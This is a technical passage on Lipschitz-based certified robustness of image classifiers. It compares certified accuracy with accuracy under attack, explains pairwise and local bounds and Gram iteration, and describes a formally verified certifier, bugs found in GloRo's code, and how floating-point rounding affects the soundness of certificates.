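The table sets certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack at the same radius. True robust accuracy lies between the two. The BRONet-M rows use the results of Lai and colleagues. The last two rows are for dense ReLU networks trained with GloRo. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified both networks in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* and attacked the one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack figure for the CIFAR-10 network comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). These two rows count all stable predictions, including wrong ones, while the other rows count only correct ones. The last column gives the maximum share of the missing certificates that a tighter proof could recover. All figures except the radii are percentages.

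| Network | Test set | Radius | Certified | Withstand attacks | Recoverable, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet-M | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 69.9 | 76.1 | 55 |
| BRONet-M | CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 55.3 | 69.7 | 56 |
| BRONet-M | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 40.4 | 62.6 | 55 |
| BRONet-M | CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 51 |
| BRONet-M | Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 29.2 | 36.3 | 60 |
| Dense ReLU | MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 40 |
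| Dense ReLU | CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1 | 66.6 | 38 |

BRONet-M has 69.9% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and 69.7% accuracy under attacks twice that size. If the attacks find nearly every adversarial example, the certified radii at this accuracy level are about half the true distances to the decision boundary. Stronger attacks would narrow the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

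For the dense CIFAR-10 network, 20.5% of predictions are neither certified nor successfully attacked. Murray takes this as a sign that the Lipschitz bound is loose for that network.

Training affects tightness too. Chiron and colleagues' network with a Lipschitz constant of 128 withstood many attacks but had almost no certificates, so its scores evidently change much more slowly near many images than the bound allows.

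### Scores that measure distance

Suppose a classifier separates two classes by the sign of one 1-Lipschitz score. The certified radius is the absolute value of the score, and it equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if that value falls at the maximum rate of 1 all the way to the boundary. If it falls at a rate of 0.5, the certificate covers half the distance. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed to avoid this loss. If the score is smooth and has slope 1 throughout a region around the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary, and the certificate is exact there.

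Brau and others proposed networks of this kind in 2023, calling them unitary-gradient networks. These networks combine orthogonal layers with activations that preserve the gradient's length.

A certificate can understate the true distance even when the score has slope 1 almost everywhere, because the score can have corners. The function max(x, y) from the earlier example has slope 1 on both of its linear pieces, but at the corner point (1, 1) it certifies only 71% of the true distance. Lowering one coordinate alone doesn't change the score there, and lowering both equally, which reduces the score fastest, reduces it at a rate of only 0.71. Networks with MinMax have many such corners, so orthogonal layers alone do not make their certificates exact. BRONet-M consists largely of length-preserving layers, yet up to 22% of the CIFAR-10 images are undecided at the largest radius.

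### One bound for each pair of classes

The factor √2 in the certificate allows for the worst pair of classes, but a separate bound for each pair can be tighter. Let wᵢ and wⱼ be the rows of the last weight matrix that produce the scores of classes i and j. If the layers before them are 1-Lipschitz, the difference between the two scores changes by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ times the change in the image. The certified radius is then the smallest value of

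(score of i − score of j) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

over all rivals j of the predicted class i. For perpendicular rows of length 1, the divisor is √2 and nothing changes. If the rows meet at 60 degrees, it is 1, and the same margin gives a radius 1.41 times as large. The runner-up no longer always decides the result. A rival that trails by 0.5 with a divisor of 1.41 allows a radius of 0.354, while one that trails by 0.6 with a divisor of 2 allows only 0.3.

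In 2022, Singla and others used last-layer normalization, which gives each row of the last matrix length 1 but does not make the rows perpendicular, so similar classes can have similar rows. The vector of scores as a whole may then no longer be 1-Lipschitz, but the certificate needs only a bound for each pair of classes. GloRo computes its pairwise bounds in the same way.

For a linear last layer, the formula gives the exact distance from the layer's input to the nearest point where two scores tie, so any remaining looseness comes from the earlier layers. Singla and Feizi replaced the last layer with the small unconstrained network described earlier, using a certificate that is exact for many inputs to shallow networks. On its own, this certificate often gave very small radii, so they trained the small network on attacked inputs and penalized its curvature. Together with the new pooling layers,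 these changes raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 3.1 points at every depth they tried. Clean accuracy also rose by at least 1.6 points, so the gain did not come only from tighter certificates.

### Bounds for one image at a time

A certificate concerns only the inputs near one image, so its Lipschitz bound need not hold for all inputs. Huang and others used this in 2021 to compute local bounds. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −3 for the image, and no change within the radius can raise this by more than 0.5. The unit stays at zero for every such change, so the program can delete its row and column from the neighbouring weight matrices before computing their spectral norms. Suppose also that a layer doubles its input along one direction and preserves it along another. If the unit for the doubled direction stays at zero, the layer's constant drops from 2 to 1 and the certified radius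 doubles.

Local bounds are slower to use because a program must recompute them for every image. Murray uses global constants because they need to be computed only once per network. Local bounds also cannot help a network whose score differences change at the maximum rate everywhere, as they do when every layer preserves the length of the gradient. Local bounds suit ReLU networks and layers that shrink some directions.

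An image-by-image analysis is not always tighter than a global Lipschitz bound. Murray ran GPUPoly, a verifier that tracks the possible range of every unit, on the same dense networks. Without accounting for rounding, it verified 41.3% of the CIFAR-10 images as correct and robust, compared with 36.0% for the global bound. GPUPoly had the easier task, because it checked only a box of changes that fits inside the Euclidean ball. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it verified 49.4%, compared with 79.5% for the global bound. GloRo trains a network to do well under the global bound, which may explain why that bound is hard to beat on these networks.

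### Approaching the spectral norm from below or above

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes every certified radius too large. The earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has a spectral norm of √45, or 6.7082. Starting from (1, 0), power iteration first gives 5, and stopping there would make the certified radii 34% too large. After one round the error is 0.5%, but over 20 such layers it would compound to about 12%. The error is larger with a bad starting vector such as (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch. Every round then gives 2.24, a third of the true value.

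Gram iteration, which Delattre and others introduced in 2023, approaches the norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can never be smaller than the largest of them. The method works as follows:

1. Replace the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value.
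2. Repeat this n times, so that the largest singular value dominates the others.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result and take the square root n times.

In the example, one round gives a matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its Frobenius norm is 45.277, and the square root of that is 6.7288.

| Rounds | Power iteration from (1, 0) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
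| 1 | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |

Stopping Gram iteration early is safe because it makes the radii too small. The iteration still has to run for several rounds, because the plain Frobenius norm is far too loose for large matrices. On Murray's networks, simple formulas of this kind overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. These errors multiplied across the layers to a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, which would leave no useful certificates.

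### A verified certifier and the flaws in GloRo's code

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about its code. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output, no change to the input within the certified radius can alter the predicted class. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms. The program uses Gram iteration and computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no uncontrolled rounding. It handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms.

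While writing it, they found three flaws in the code that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), the paper that introduced GloRo:

- **Small weights.** To avoid dividing by zero, the power iteration adds 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before rescaling it. If the true length is much smaller than that, each round shrinks the vector and the estimate comes out too low.
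- **Tied scores.** The code should exclude only the predicted class when it looks for rivals, but it excludes every class with the same score. If all scores are equal, no rivals remain and the code certifies the output at any radius, even though the input lies on the decision boundary.
- **Rounding.** For extremely small weights, around 10⁻³⁸, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certifies everything.

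To exploit the error with small weights, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. Each step leaves the network's outputs and its true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. But GloRo's code eventually computed a tiny Lipschitz constant for the network and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images the code certified.

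An attacker who knows the weights can try to trigger the tied-score error without changing the network, by searching for an input that makes every score zero. This search succeeded on all three GloRo-trained networks tested.

The published code was almost right for those networks as trained, on ordinary test images. The verified program's certified accuracy was 0.01 points lower than the code's on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code adequate for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use. Their certifier took 19 hours to compute the bounds for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray later cut this to 20 seconds by running Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven limit on the rounding error.

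### Rounding breaks the Lipschitz condition

Even an exact certifier's proof applies only to a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds the result of nearly every operation. Two almost identical images can lead to different rounding somewhere in the network, which changes the scores by an amount that does not shrink as the images get closer. The deployed network therefore has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense.

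Murray looked for cases in which rounding in 32-bit arithmetic invalidates the verified program's certificates. A search near the decision boundary found 30 such cases for each of the three networks, but at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. Attacks on the certified test images at the standard radii found none. The search is incomplete, but it suggests that rounding does little harm to honestly trained networks of this size.

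A dishonest developer can exploit rounding errors to produce false certificates. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and constants in the output layer that cancel it. In exact arithmetic, these additions have almost no effect on the scores and none on the Lipschitz constant. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.06 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the signal before the constants cancel. The network kept a clean accuracy of 98.33%, and the verified program certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, attacks found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation invalidated 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

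### The cost of allowing for rounding

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts a limit on the rounding error. The program certifies an image at radius ε if, for every rival class,

computed margin − K·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where K bounds how fast the exact margin can change. E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin for the image itself, and E₂ limits it for every altered image within the radius. The proof needs both because it passes from the computed margin to the exact one at the original image, applies the Lipschitz bound, and then returns to computed values at the altered image.

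The program finds these limits by tracking the possible error from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by slightly more than its spectral norm and adds new error proportional to the length of its input vector. The program can also tighten the limits before deployment by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the 32-bit values deviate. Murray proved the theory with a proof checker, but the program that applies it is unverified.

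The table gives certified accuracy in %.

| Test set | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, accounting for rounding error halves the certified accuracy. Most of this loss probably comes from conservative error bounds, since the attacks at the standard radius changed no certified predictions on the test set. The bounds grow with the norm of the input vector, which for CIFAR-10 is about 207 times the radius. For a network with the same hidden layers trained on handwritten characters, the norm was 35 times the radius, and the share of certified predictions fell by only 1.2 points.

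ImageNet would be harder at small radii. Its images have 49 times as many colour values as CIFAR images, so at similar brightness their vectors are seven times as long. The ratio of vector length to radius would be about 1,450 at radius 36/255 and about 200 at radius 1. On the networks Murray tested, 64-bit arithmetic avoids the problem, and accounting for rounding removed no certificates.

### Bfloat16 and the published accuracies

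The 16-bit formats are much less precise. Murray's program certified nothing in float16, which keeps 11 significant binary digits. It rejects any float16 network with a layer of 2,048 or more inputs, because the error limits become useless. Bfloat16 keeps only 8 digits, so the same rule would reject networks with a layer of 256 or more inputs. The LipNeXt networks in the ImageNet scaling study are 1,024 to 4,096 channels wide, so this method could not certify them if every operation ran in bfloat16. Many processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which reduces the error. Murray leaves analyzing such hardware to future work.

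A certificate depends only on the finished weights and the arithmetic used for predictions, so training in bfloat16 does not by itself invalidate it. A developer can convert the weights to 64-bit precision, compute upper bounds on their spectral norms and run the network at that precision. But the norms may not be exactly 1, even if the optimizer is designed to keep them there. Rounding a weight to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%. If each of 100 matrices in a chain had a norm of 1.001, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.105. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt falls by 14.4 points between radii of 36/255 and 72/255, so assuming a constant of 1 when it is really 1.105 would overstate the certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 1.5 points. LipNeXt corrects the singular values after each pass through the data, which makes a large drift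 unlikely.

Tobler and Murray rechecked only dense ReLU networks, and the best of them on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 57.7%. Murray describes the 2026 method as the first Lipschitz-based one that is both efficient and sound for rounded arithmetic. The method was not tested on the convolutional networks or LipNeXt, so their published accuracies still depend on proofs that assume exact real arithmetic. Extending the method to them looks feasible. Murray expects that it already covers convolutions if there are safe bounds on their spectral norms, and that residual connections would add one more error term. The absolute values in LipNeXt meet the theory's conditions, but its last pooling layer takes square roots, whose rounding errors the theory does not yet cover.
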